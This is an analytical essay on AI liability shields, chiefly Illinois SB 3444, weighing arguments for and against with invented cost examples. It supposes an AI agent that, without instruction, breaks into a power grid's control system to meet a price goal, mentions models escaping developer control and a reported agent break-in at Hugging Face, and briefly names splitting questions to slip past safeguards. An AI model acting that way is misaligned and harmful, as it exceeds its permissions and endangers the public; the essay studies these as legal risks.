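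Someone who compared budgets would find no difference between the two. A legislature judging a shield would therefore have to know what the money bought, which is hard to write into a statute. A rule can require a developer to test for chemical weapons risks, or even to split up its questions, but it cannot easily require staff to think of the next trick before an attacker does, or a manager to listen when a junior engineer is worried.

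A regulator must check companies whether or not they cause harm, but a court investigates only after harm has happened. Shavell (2013), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce than regulation, so a court can often afford to examine a company's behaviour in more detail. This advantage is limited for catastrophes, because the detailed investigation starts only after people have died.

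*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each method costs to run. A frontier AI catastrophe could bankrupt the developer, and victims may fail in court, which favours regulation. But the developer usually knows far more about its own model than any official does, which favours liability. Together, these are reasons to have both, and reasons against a shield that replaces liability with a fixed list of conditions.

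### Reputation and managers' motives

In the example, the shielded company spends on safety only because it fears losing customers, so the result depends heavily on the assumed $15bn loss of business. If the loss were $40bn, a free shield would reduce the company's safety spending only from $161m to $139m. If it were $8bn, the shielded company would spend nothing on safety.

Reputation works best when the people at risk are also the customers and understand the danger. Schwartzstein and Shleifer note that market pressure could then make companies careful even without liability. But the passengers in the railway station had bought nothing from the developer. Its customers might leave in disgust or because they expected new restrictions on the model, but they might also stay if the model was still the best available. If the public blamed the whole industry, rivals could suffer too, and the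 developer would again bear only part of the loss it caused.

Many people who run AI companies also care about not killing anyone. Suppose the managers of the $50bn company treat a catastrophe as if it cost them another $30bn on top of the company's own losses. They then spend $208m on safety without the shield and $150m with a free one. The shield still raises the chance of a catastrophe, but by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.3. Managers who fear prison would react similarly, and a civil shield would leave that threat in place. Shavell suggests criminal liability as one remedy when a company has too few assets for civil liability to deter it.

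Managers' personal incentives can also make them less careful. A manager who expects to sell shares and leave within two years may ignore a danger that is likely to appear in the third. Liability does little to influence this manager unless investors know about the risk and lower the share price before the manager sells. Requirements that apply before release have an advantage here, because the manager cannot leave the cost of meeting them to a successor.

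SB 3444 would also leave ordinary liability in place for smaller accidents, and some of the spending that prevents those accidents would also make catastrophes less likely. If a developer already spent $100m on such safeguards, and they worked equally well against very large harms, a free shield could reduce its spending on care only from $161m to $100m. This strengthens the case for a shield with a high threshold, but much less so for biological weapons or a model that escapes human control, because the precautions they require may do little to prevent everyday accidents.

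### When the company would not survive

Suppose that after a $200bn catastrophe every customer would leave and the government would close the company. The company would lose its full $50bn whether or not the victims could sue, so it would spend $161m on safety with or without the shield.

A free shield would then not reduce safety. But the company would have no reason to accept a shield that required it to spend more than $161m, because the shield would not save it from ruin. The assumption that a developer already has everything to lose is the one many defenders of a shield find most helpful, but it also removes the best argument for using a shield to obtain more care. The assumption is also rather extreme, since a large company that trains AI models alongside another profitable business might well avoid ruin.

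Liability also becomes less adequate as the possible harm grows. If the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the best amount to spend on safety would be about $530m, but liability would still make the $50bn company spend only $161m. The same problem appears if safety is expensive. Suppose the harm was again $200bn, but it took $500m to reduce risk as much as $100m does in the original example. Society would be best off if the company spent about $693m. The company would spend nothing without a shield, and nothing with a free shield if lost business was the only cost it still bore. A strictly checked shield that saved it $35bn of liability could lead it to spend up to about $437m, which makes this the most favourable case for a shield in the example.

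## The strongest case for a shield

In the invented example, a demanding and well-checked shield made a developer more careful. Most people who argue for shields have other reasons. The policy writer Dean Ball gives the fullest account of them in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He accepts that tort law should govern businesses that use AI and that developers should be liable for their own accidents, but he objects to making developers liable when other people misuse their models.

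### Useful models that stay unreleased

Suppose a new model would bring $10bn of benefits, of which its developer would earn $1bn. Suppose also that criminals would use it to do $2bn of expected harm, however careful the developer was. The release would leave society $8bn better off. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1bn, so it would not release the model.

Ball imagines that humans have no higher reasoning until someone finds a spring whose water gives them full intelligence and starts selling it. If the seller were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody would stay in the business for long. Courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, but Ball doubts this would help, because almost any human act is foreseeable to a company that sells intelligence.

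Senator Cynthia Lummis raised a related worry in the RISE Act, her U.S. Senate bill on AI tools for professionals. According to the bill's findings, unclear liability is slowing the adoption of AI in medicine, law and finance. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball adds that liability for innovative technologies is often limited. His examples in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* include Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers.

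In the $10bn example, the developer is strictly liable, so it pays however careful it was. Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing and would release the model. That is partly why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI defends even strict liability, arguing that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That defence fails for the model in the example, which is well worth releasing but would still lose its developer money. The argument from lost benefits is therefore strong against strict liability but much weaker against negligence, which is the claim victims would be most likely to win without a shield.

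Ball could answer that nobody knows what a jury will consider reasonable. In *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he concedes that courts might eventually define reasonable care in a way that protects all but the worst firms, but he doubts that tort law works so neatly in practice. The uncertainty is real, but there is little evidence that it keeps frontier models off the market. The RISE Act's findings give no example of this happening. Ramakrishnan describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop and deploy new systems "at breakneck speed", all without a shield.

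Illinois SB 3444 would also leave most of the uncertainty in place. A hospital deciding whether to use a model worries about wrong diagnoses, not about a disaster with 100 victims. Ball's list of protected technologies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because legislatures tend to protect industries they already value. His best example is software, which has grown quickly with little exposure to lawsuits. But he says this exposure is low partly because tort law mostly deals with physical harm, so the example offers little support for a shield against claims over mass deaths.

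### Judges, juries and hindsight

After 150 people have died, the one test the railway company left out will look obvious. The company may have run 400 others, but the jury will spend most of the trial on the missing one. The verdict may also come five years after the release, when everyone in the industry has learned to split up questions and the old methods look primitive.

Ball adds that very few tort cases go to trial, so courts produce few precedents, and the cases they do decide arrive in no sensible order. By his account, only about half the money from tort litigation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. He also fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back more than a month in its competition with China.

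In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball discusses the weedkiller Roundup. Lawsuits over it have cost Monsanto and its parent company, Bayer, more than $10bn, although the Environmental Protection Agency had not classified it as carcinogenic. He writes that everyone would think it absurd if the agency had found Roundup dangerous and a jury had declared it safe. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on systems that act for their users, partly supports his worry, arguing that most judges and juries lack the machine-learning expertise needed to judge whether an AI's output was reasonable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model provides an academic defence of letting a regulator decide in advance instead.

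But in the Roundup cases, an expert agency had examined the product. SB 3444 doesn't require any agency to examine a model or a protocol, so a court would have no expert judgement to defer to. Juries would also still face technical questions. A jury deciding whether the railway company was reckless would have to work out what the company's managers had understood about a technical risk, and it would do so years later, knowing how many people had died. Courts would also have to decide whether the company had adhered to its protocol and whether its new model differed materially from an older one.

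There are milder remedies for a lack of expertise. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts look at how a system is built, for instance whether it stops for a person's approval before it does something irreversible or harms a third party. A jury can check that without understanding how the model works. Companies can also protect themselves to some extent under existing law. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) encourages them to follow the federal government's AI risk management framework, partly because doing so would reduce their liability. A legislature could strengthen this protection by presuming that a developer took reasonable care if it met a standard set by outsiders.

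The lack of expertise can even be an argument for liability. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, and a writer at the Institute for Law & AI have debated this, and both think that governments know little about managing AI risk. The institute's writer concludes that the law should therefore make companies, which know more, bear the cost of mistakes and let them find the best precautions. A Lawfare article on the same question argues that administrative regulation is preferable to tort law if only one can be chosen, but that tort law is still useful, especially until such regulation exists.

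### What a shield could buy

A state cannot easily order a company to look for dangers nobody has imagined, but it can reward it for looking. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is worrying because society depends on developers to discover them. A shield could reduce that fear.

A voluntary shield may also survive legal challenges better than a mandate. This has mattered more since December 2025, when an executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

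Some advocates want a great deal from developers in return for a shield. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes private governance of AI, would have government set the safety outcomes and let competing private certifiers write and enforce the detailed standards. Companies that met those standards would get liability protection. Hadfield and Freedman discussed the plan, which was in California's SB 813, on *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

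SB 3444 would grant a shield mainly in exchange for published safety protocols, which the public already gets without one. California has required large developers to publish them since January 2026, and New York has enacted a similar law. Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027, although McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the start of transparency reporting and audits a year later. The delay hardly matters to readers, because people in Illinois can already read online the protocols that California requires.

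For the same reason, the objection holds in states that have no such law. If Ohio copied SB 3444, its residents would give up negligence claims in exchange for documents that are already online. Ohio still couldn't punish a developer that broke its protocol, because SB 3444 has no penalties of its own. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that each of the three existing laws can be enforced only by its own state's attorney general, so Ohio couldn't use those either. It could get the power to punish developers by copying California's law instead.

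The objection is weaker for companies with little revenue. The Illinois law and California's duty to publish a protocol both apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500m. A start-up with rich investors could spend $300m training a model before it sold anything, and neither state would make it publish a protocol. SB 3444 would give it a reason to publish one. But a legislature could close this gap without a shield, by applying the duty to any company that spends that much on training.

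Federal testing is the best thing a state could ask for in return for a shield. None of the three state laws requires a developer to let federal scientists test its models, and a state cannot make a federal agency test them. A shield that lasted only while the developer gave the agency access could therefore secure access that those laws don't require. SB 3444 makes a federal agreement an alternative to the ordinary publication route, so a developer that wants to keep the agency out can publish instead. Several companies have also agreed to federal testing without a shield, so the bill would partly reward them for decisions they have already made.

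Congress may eventually require outside testing anyway. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would make developers submit to review by independent verification organisations. Anthropic's draft bill includes regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' summary, which mentions no liability shield. But neither proposal is law, so a state that wants federal testing soon might still find the exchange worthwhile.

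Ball himself has written a bill that requires publication but gives developers no liability defence for having published. His draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would make developers that spend at least $1bn on AI research over three years publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which they would stop training or deployment. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this. The draft would suspend some new state rules for developers for three years, but it preserves laws of general application, including the common law. It also describes the tort tradition as better suited than static regulation to a fast-moving technology. Under Ball's *Framework*, by contrast, a developer has to pass yearly audits to earn its shield.

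### One rulebook for fifty states

In her testimony for SB 3444, OpenAI's Niedermeyer said that the patchwork of state rules could "create friction without meaningfully improving safety", PPC Land reports. A safety team that has to write fifty slightly different reports has less time for testing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Frazier made a constitutional argument to the House Judiciary Committee that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models because they so directly affect national security and the national economy.

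CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn through 2035, including about $561bn in extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to judge the cost of liability for catastrophes.

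A state shield cannot create a single standard of liability. If Illinois had a shield and Indiana did not, the railway families' rights might depend on which side of the state line the station was on. No developer can know where a disaster will happen, so it would still have to plan for ordinary negligence law. Carmakers and drug companies already sell the same products under fifty versions of tort law.

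Congress could create a single standard, but it might well choose one that imposes more liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would set federal rules and allow negligence and strict liability claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, as Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

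Full uniformity also looks less likely than it did when Niedermeyer testified. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, announced a revision that would leave stricter state laws in force. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and took full control of six more state governments. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress.

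### Blaming the person who misused the tool

If a scammer uses the telephone, his victims cannot sue the telephone company. Ball points out that an electricity company may be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer misuses the power. He thinks AI will become a foundation for everything else, as these utilities are, and that its developers cannot pay for all the harm people do with it.

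Ball also worries that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on a model from Anthropic. If a business used Manus carelessly and hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.

Lummis's RISE Act applies the principle to professionals. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* quotes a statement from her office that licensed professionals "are ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make".

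This works fairly well for a doctor, who can examine the patient, reject the model's suggestion and insure against mistakes. The bill also requires the developer to warn professionals about known limitations and the ways the product fails. An injured patient can still sue someone who could have prevented the injury. The railway attacker, by contrast, has no money, and no warning from the developer would have stopped him, so holding him alone responsible leaves the families without compensation.

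The comparison with telephones is also imperfect, because a telephone company carries its customers' words without helping to write them, whereas the railway company's model composed part of the attacker's instructions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls it unconscionable to let developers keep weak safeguards and then blame the user who got past them. The paper would let them blame the user only if the attempt was sophisticated. It is unclear whether splitting a question into harmless-looking pieces counts as sophisticated, but a court could decide after hearing what other developers were testing for at the time.

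Developers can already argue under ordinary tort law that the criminal is responsible. The shield would change the result only if that defence failed and the developer would otherwise be liable.

Ball's position demands more of developers than his comparisons suggest. He notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. He imagines criminals using AI to commit 10,000 frauds a day and calls it "fundamentally unjust" to leave the whole problem to the police and the taxpayer. His proposed shield covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from its developer's own systems and attacked people, the developer would remain liable.

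SB 3444 would also shield the developer in that case, if the harm was large enough and the developer met the conditions. Its autonomy clause covers such attacks, where there is no criminal or professional to blame instead. The argument from misuse therefore supports at most the bill's weapons clause.

A legislature could deal with plaintiffs who pursue the richest defendant by making each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. A developer that was 5 percent responsible for $900m of harm would owe $45m. This would protect a developer that played a small part, but not one that played a large part.

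### Small and open-weight developers

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. They cannot watch what users do with the model or take it back. Ball argues that any liability for these developers would in practice be strict, because companies that keep their weights private can always add safeguards, making open developers look careless by comparison.

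Small developers have a related problem with insurance. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to use in calculating premiums, and one large claim could exceed everything a start-up owns. Ball recalls the insurance crisis of the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left day-care providers and makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggling to find affordable cover.

Illinois's SB 3444 would not help most small developers, because they have never trained a model large or expensive enough to meet its definition of a frontier model. A start-up that spent $5 million on its only model could publish every document the bill requires and still face ordinary negligence law. A small company that further trains somebody else's open-weight frontier model might argue that it has "trained" a frontier model, but the bill does not settle whether that counts.

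More companies would meet the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100m today would cost $25m in four years. Ball criticises fixed thresholds because they eventually impose regulation on firms that cannot afford to comply. In a shield, a fixed threshold would eventually extend protection to smaller firms.

Even so, a start-up would benefit more from help with insurance for smaller claims than from a shield against catastrophic ones. A company worth $20m can lose no more than $20m, however large the claim. Ordinary lawsuits are much more likely to ruin it, and SB 3444 leaves those in place.

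Large open-weight developers would qualify, and the conditions would suit them well. The protocol has to cover monitoring only if the developer itself deploys the model, and a developer that merely released the weights could argue that it had not deployed the model.

Ball's claim that liability would always be strict for open-weight developers goes too far, because negligence law does not require the safest available method regardless of its drawbacks. A jury can consider that open weights let hospitals keep their records private and let researchers study the model. It might undervalue those benefits, though, because the case would focus on the people who died rather than those who benefit. Ball's draft statute offers a modest remedy by requiring courts to consider how the developer distributed the model and who controlled the system when the harm occurred, without creating a presumption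 for either side.

### The form of shield that fits these arguments

Ball's *Framework* proposes the shield that comes closest to one these arguments could justify. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that passed their audits would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. Specialised bodies could serve open-weight developers or small companies.

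The main danger is that developers would choose the most lenient auditor. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent auditor's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid lax auditors. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it if that exposed several innocent companies to lawsuits. Auditors also need time to learn the work. MultiState notes that Illinois delayed its audit requirement until 2028, which leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

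Ball suggests that a legislature could limit full protection to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500m of property damage. Above that level, the developer would get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. SB 3444 does the reverse, since ordinary law applies to small harms and the shield covers only the largest.

Ball also thinks that liability only weakly deters catastrophes, because managers ignore such extreme losses. If he is right, removing that liability would do little damage to safety, which could help to defend the SB 3444 approach. But managers who ignore the liability would also have little reason to do more testing in exchange for a shield, so the state could not expect much testing in return.

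These arguments do not support a shield that requires only publication. Publication gives courts no expert finding to rely on, and most of what developers would have to publish is already public. The requirement makes more sense in the RISE Act, where the doctor who reads about a product's limitations also decides whether to trust it with a patient. The passengers in the railway station had no such decision to make, so someone else would have had to test the model for them. A legislature that relies on these arguments should therefore make the shield depend on an outside examination before release and continued compliance afterwards, and should limit it to cases of human misuse.

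## The strongest case against: who bears the loss

Even a shield with demanding conditions makes someone else bear losses the developer would otherwise have paid for. Suppose a firm that buys electricity for factories runs an AI agent on a frontier model. One freezing night, without being told to, the agent breaks into a regional grid's control system to push the price down and causes a four-day blackout. Five hundred people die, thousands are seriously injured, and pipes burst across the region. The harm comes to $10bn, excluding lost sales, which negligence law rarely compensates.

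Illinois's SB 3444 would probably treat this as a critical harm, because the agent acted alone and a human who did the same would have committed a crime. The developer had published and followed its protocol, but it had never tested whether the model would break into other people's systems to reach a goal. A jury would find that omission careless. The table uses invented figures to show how the loss is divided before anyone sues.

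| Who bears the loss at first | Amount | Could they recover it from a careless developer under ordinary law? |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and their families | $5.0bn | Yes |
| Owners of uninsured property | $0.7bn | Yes |
| Property insurers | $1.8bn | Yes, in their customers' place |
| Private health insurers | $0.9bn | Usually, in the same way |
| Public health programmes such as Medicaid | $0.6bn | Usually |
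| Hospitals whose patients cannot pay | $0.2bn | Usually, out of the patient's award |
| State, local and federal emergency work and relief | $0.8bn | Often not |

An insurer that pays a customer's claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, which lawyers call subrogation. The insurer's right is no better than the customer's, so a shield that defeats a homeowner's claim also defeats the insurer's. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of police and rescue services, so taxpayers would probably pay most of the $0.8bn for emergency work with or without a shield. Who pays the other $9.2bn depends on who can be sued.

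### The defendant that remains

SB 3444 protects only developers, so the claims would move to the electricity buyer, which is the deployer. How much the deployer pays depends on its wealth and on the state's rule about shared fault. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole sum from any responsible defendant, which can then ask the others to contribute. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so if a jury puts 60 percent of the fault on the developer and 40 percent on the deployer, the deployer owes only 40 percent of the damages.

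| State's rule | Shield? | If the deployer has only $100m | If the deployer can pay whatever it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | No | Developer pays $9.1bn, deployer $0.1bn | Developer pays $5.5bn, deployer $3.7bn |
| Joint and several | Yes | Deployer pays $0.1bn; $9.1bn unpaid | Deployer pays $9.2bn |
| Several only | No | Developer pays $5.5bn, deployer $0.1bn; $3.6bn unpaid | Developer pays $5.5bn, deployer $3.7bn |
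| Several only | Yes | Deployer pays $0.1bn; $9.1bn unpaid | Deployer pays $3.7bn; $5.5bn unpaid |

The table assumes that the developer can pay. It assumes that the shield also stops the deployer from recovering a share from the developer, a question SB 3444 leaves open. It also assumes that a jury can assign fault to a developer nobody can sue. If a jury can't, the deployer's share under several liability would be larger.

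Once the developer is immune, the state's rule makes no difference if the deployer is poor. That is a realistic case, since *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal advice, notes that the providers are often young companies with little money and possible liabilities far above their assets. If the deployer is rich, the rule decides whether it or the victims pay for the developer's carelessness. Illinois mixes the two rules. Victims there can generally collect everything from a defendant that was at least 25 percent at fault, so a rich deployer would probably pay the full $9.2bn.

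The deployer could get little of the money back under its contract. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer comparable terms. A deployer that had spent $3m on the model in that period could recover at most $3m. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarises a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that businesses using other companies' AI tools already carry most of the risk. But the deployer at least agreed to its contract. The people in the blackout made no such agreement, and a shield could take away their claim against the developer, which no contract between two companies could do.

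Defenders can answer that the deployer chose to connect an agent to the electricity market and should have supervised it. That justifies the deployer's 40 percent, but not making the deployer pay for a test that only the developer could have run during training. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites its author's earlier argument for the opposite arrangement in a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, where the developer's liability would be strict, limited in amount and exclusive, so that nobody else would have to pay.

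### Whether the developer could pay

SB 3444 would bar negligence claims by the families of the 500 people killed in the blackout, but victims of a smaller blackout could still bring theirs. Illinois's new safety law, SB 315, would not help the families because it creates no right for injured people to sue. The title of Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* is overstated, though, because SB 315 does not shield developers from ordinary tort claims.

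The richest developers could pay for a $10bn harm, so it is wrong to reply that their victims would lose little of value because the developer would go bankrupt anyway. Anthropic had $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to the registration statement quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The $9.1bn bill in the table would take about 7 percent of the combined sum. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's November share offering raised about $81bn, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107bn including private placements. At the offer price, investors valued the company at roughly $1.4tn to $1.5tn. CSIS notes that it has also agreed to pay a $1.5bn copyright settlement from its own funds.

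It is less clear whether OpenAI could have paid $9.1bn. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, published by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07bn and an operating loss of $20.92bn. On those figures, OpenAI could not have paid the claim from a year's earnings and would have had to use its reserves or ask investors for money. Investors might well have agreed if they still thought the company was worth far more than the claim.

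The reply is stronger for larger harms. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, has described a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe event causes about $100bn in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Anthropic could cover that on paper. But it has committed about $895bn to computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70bn falls due within 12 months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). After a catastrophe, its share price would probably collapse, and raising more money would be difficult. In a bankruptcy, the victims would usually share what was left with the company's suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

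Victims would still recover something if the developer went bankrupt. Suppose a start-up worth $12bn before the blackout had only $4bn left when its creditors divided it, and half went to the victims and their insurers. They would recover $2bn of their $9.2bn. Since a lawsuit cannot fully compensate these victims, there is reason to consider a compensation fund or compulsory insurance, but the shortfall is a poor reason to leave the $2bn with the start-up's shareholders and lenders.

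### Documents that only a lawsuit brings out

Suppose an engineer at the developer had proposed the missing test and a manager had refused because it would delay the release by two weeks. The published transparency report would probably omit this exchange. The victims could find it in discovery, and once it was public, other developers and their customers could learn from it.

Defenders of a shield reply that regulators can compel documents too, and that this is in some ways better than discovery. A regulator with the right powers can request documents before anyone is hurt, whereas victims can sue only afterwards. It can also read material too dangerous to publish. Discovery often makes less public than critics imagine, because courts seal documents and companies settle on confidential terms. Officials do investigate AI developers; CSIS mentions a coalition of state attorneys general that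 opened a wide-ranging investigation of OpenAI in June 2026.

But an attorney general has a fixed budget and many other companies to watch, while lawyers working for a share of $9.2bn have a strong incentive to read a million emails. Regulators also tend to keep what they collect confidential unless they bring a case. SB 3444 does not give any agency new power to demand documents, so under that bill the reply depends entirely on powers in other laws.

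Victims could still obtain some discovery under the shield. They could sue the deployer and subpoena the developer's files, although judges try to spare companies outside a case from expensive searches. They could also allege that the developer was reckless, though perhaps without having seen the files that would prove it. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. That allegation might fit SB 3444's exception, but knowing that a model could do harm is not the same as consciously disregarding a serious risk that it would.

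### How insurers treat AI losses

An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base policies for AI risks on simulated tests of how often a model makes errors, which amount to an audit. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) adds that insurers now ask applicants for evaluation results and model cards (short published descriptions of a model). Applicants have a reason to answer accurately, because an insurer may later use a wrong answer to refuse a claim. If the law protects a developer from claims over the largest harms, its insurer has no reason to ask about those harms.

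How much inspection would be lost depends on how much insurers cover now, which is very little for frontier developers. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re's policy for AI errors covers up to $50m. The head of Testudo, a specialist insurer, told the newspaper that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

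In the blackout, a $300m policy would pay about 3 percent of the developer's bill. If the chance of such a claim were 1 in 500 each year, the insurer's expected payment would be $600,000 a year, too little to pay for many inspectors. Under a shield, the insurer would still cover smaller accidents, so it would have some reason to test the model. A shield passed today would therefore only slightly reduce inspection by developers' insurers. The greater harm would come later, because insurers will not develop cover for a liability that the law has abolished. CSIS says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

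Insurance for AI risks is scarce for reasons unrelated to liability shields. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, assessed generative AI in 2025 against nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable, and CSIS reports that it failed three outright. Two of these were the maximum possible loss and information, since insurers cannot easily see how their customers use AI. On the size of losses, a senior Aon broker quoted in aicentral's *The coverage gap* thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from businesses that use the same faulty model. Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports.

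Most deployers rely on ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An AIUC report co-written by researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimates that over 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is in this "silent" cover and is largely unpriced. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

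Insurers are preparing to withdraw some of that cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI at insurers' request, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026.

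Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to do so, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. However, a coverage specialist told Insurance Journal (2026) that she expects rapid adoption in most kinds of policy. Hindustan Times reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

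These exclusions make the shield's effect on deployers worse. If the electricity buyer's policy contained the broadest one, the insurer might pay nothing for the blackout deaths, even though the shield had made the buyer the main defendant. The buyer's cyber policy might not help either. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, says it is far from clear that existing wording covers what an agent does on its own.

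A shield would give property insurers more reason to worry about frontier models, since they could no longer recover their $1.8bn from the developer. But they insure homeowners and shops, and have no right to examine the developer's tests. They could only raise premiums or exclude the risk, and neither would make the model safer.

### Knowledge that arrives after the statute

Suppose that a year after the shield becomes law, researchers find that agents are much more likely to break into outside systems when they are close to missing a target. Within six months, most careful developers test for this. A developer that still doesn't could be found negligent without any new legislation, because a jury would compare its conduct with what a reasonable company knew at the time. But under SB 3444, the developer would keep its shield if its protocol had never promised the test.

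SB 3444 lists seven subjects for a protocol, such as testing and security. These are so general that they will age slowly, and developers can update the details without waiting for the legislature. The objection that statutory lists become outdated therefore applies less to this bill than to a shield that listed specific tests. But the bill avoids obsolete rules mainly by having few rules, and nothing in it obliges developers to keep up with what others have learned.

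Legislatures can revise a list, or let an agency do it more quickly. But CSIS recounts that Congress debated federal cybersecurity legislation from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed major rules only for narrow areas. Revising a shield may be harder still, because every developer it protects will lobby against stricter conditions. An expiry date would help by making developers argue for renewal instead of merely blocking a change.

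Juries decide years later and with hindsight, so an agency that updated its list every six months could give developers clearer and earlier guidance. The list would still miss some dangers, and only ordinary liability would give developers a reason to deal with those not yet listed.

### Whether the costs fall on the public

In the blackout, if the deployer is poor and the state uses joint and several liability, the shield moves $9.1bn of losses from the developer to others. Victims and uninsured owners bear about $5.6bn, and insurers bear about $2.7bn, which they will try to pass on in higher premiums. Public health programmes bear about $0.6bn and hospitals most of the rest. Critics often say that a shield shifts the costs of AI onto the public, which is misleading if "the public" means taxpayers, since most of the loss stays with the people who were harmed. The taxpayers' share would grow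 over time, as injured people who received no damages turned to disability benefits and public health care.

Moving a cost does not by itself make society poorer, and it can save money. Ball estimates that only about half the money from tort litigation reaches victims, which implies that several billion dollars of the developer's payment would go to lawyers and administration. A shield would avoid much of that. But it still matters who bears the loss, because a widow with two children cannot spread the loss of her husband's income the way an insurer can spread $1.8bn over millions of policies.

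When the developer takes less care, society's total losses rise. In the earlier example of a $50bn company and a possible $200bn catastrophe, liability gave victims a 1-in-500 chance of receiving everything the company had, an expected payment of $100m. The cheap shield took that payment away and raised the expected harm by $933m. About nine-tenths of the extra burden on everyone but the developer was therefore new harm, and the rest was lost compensation.

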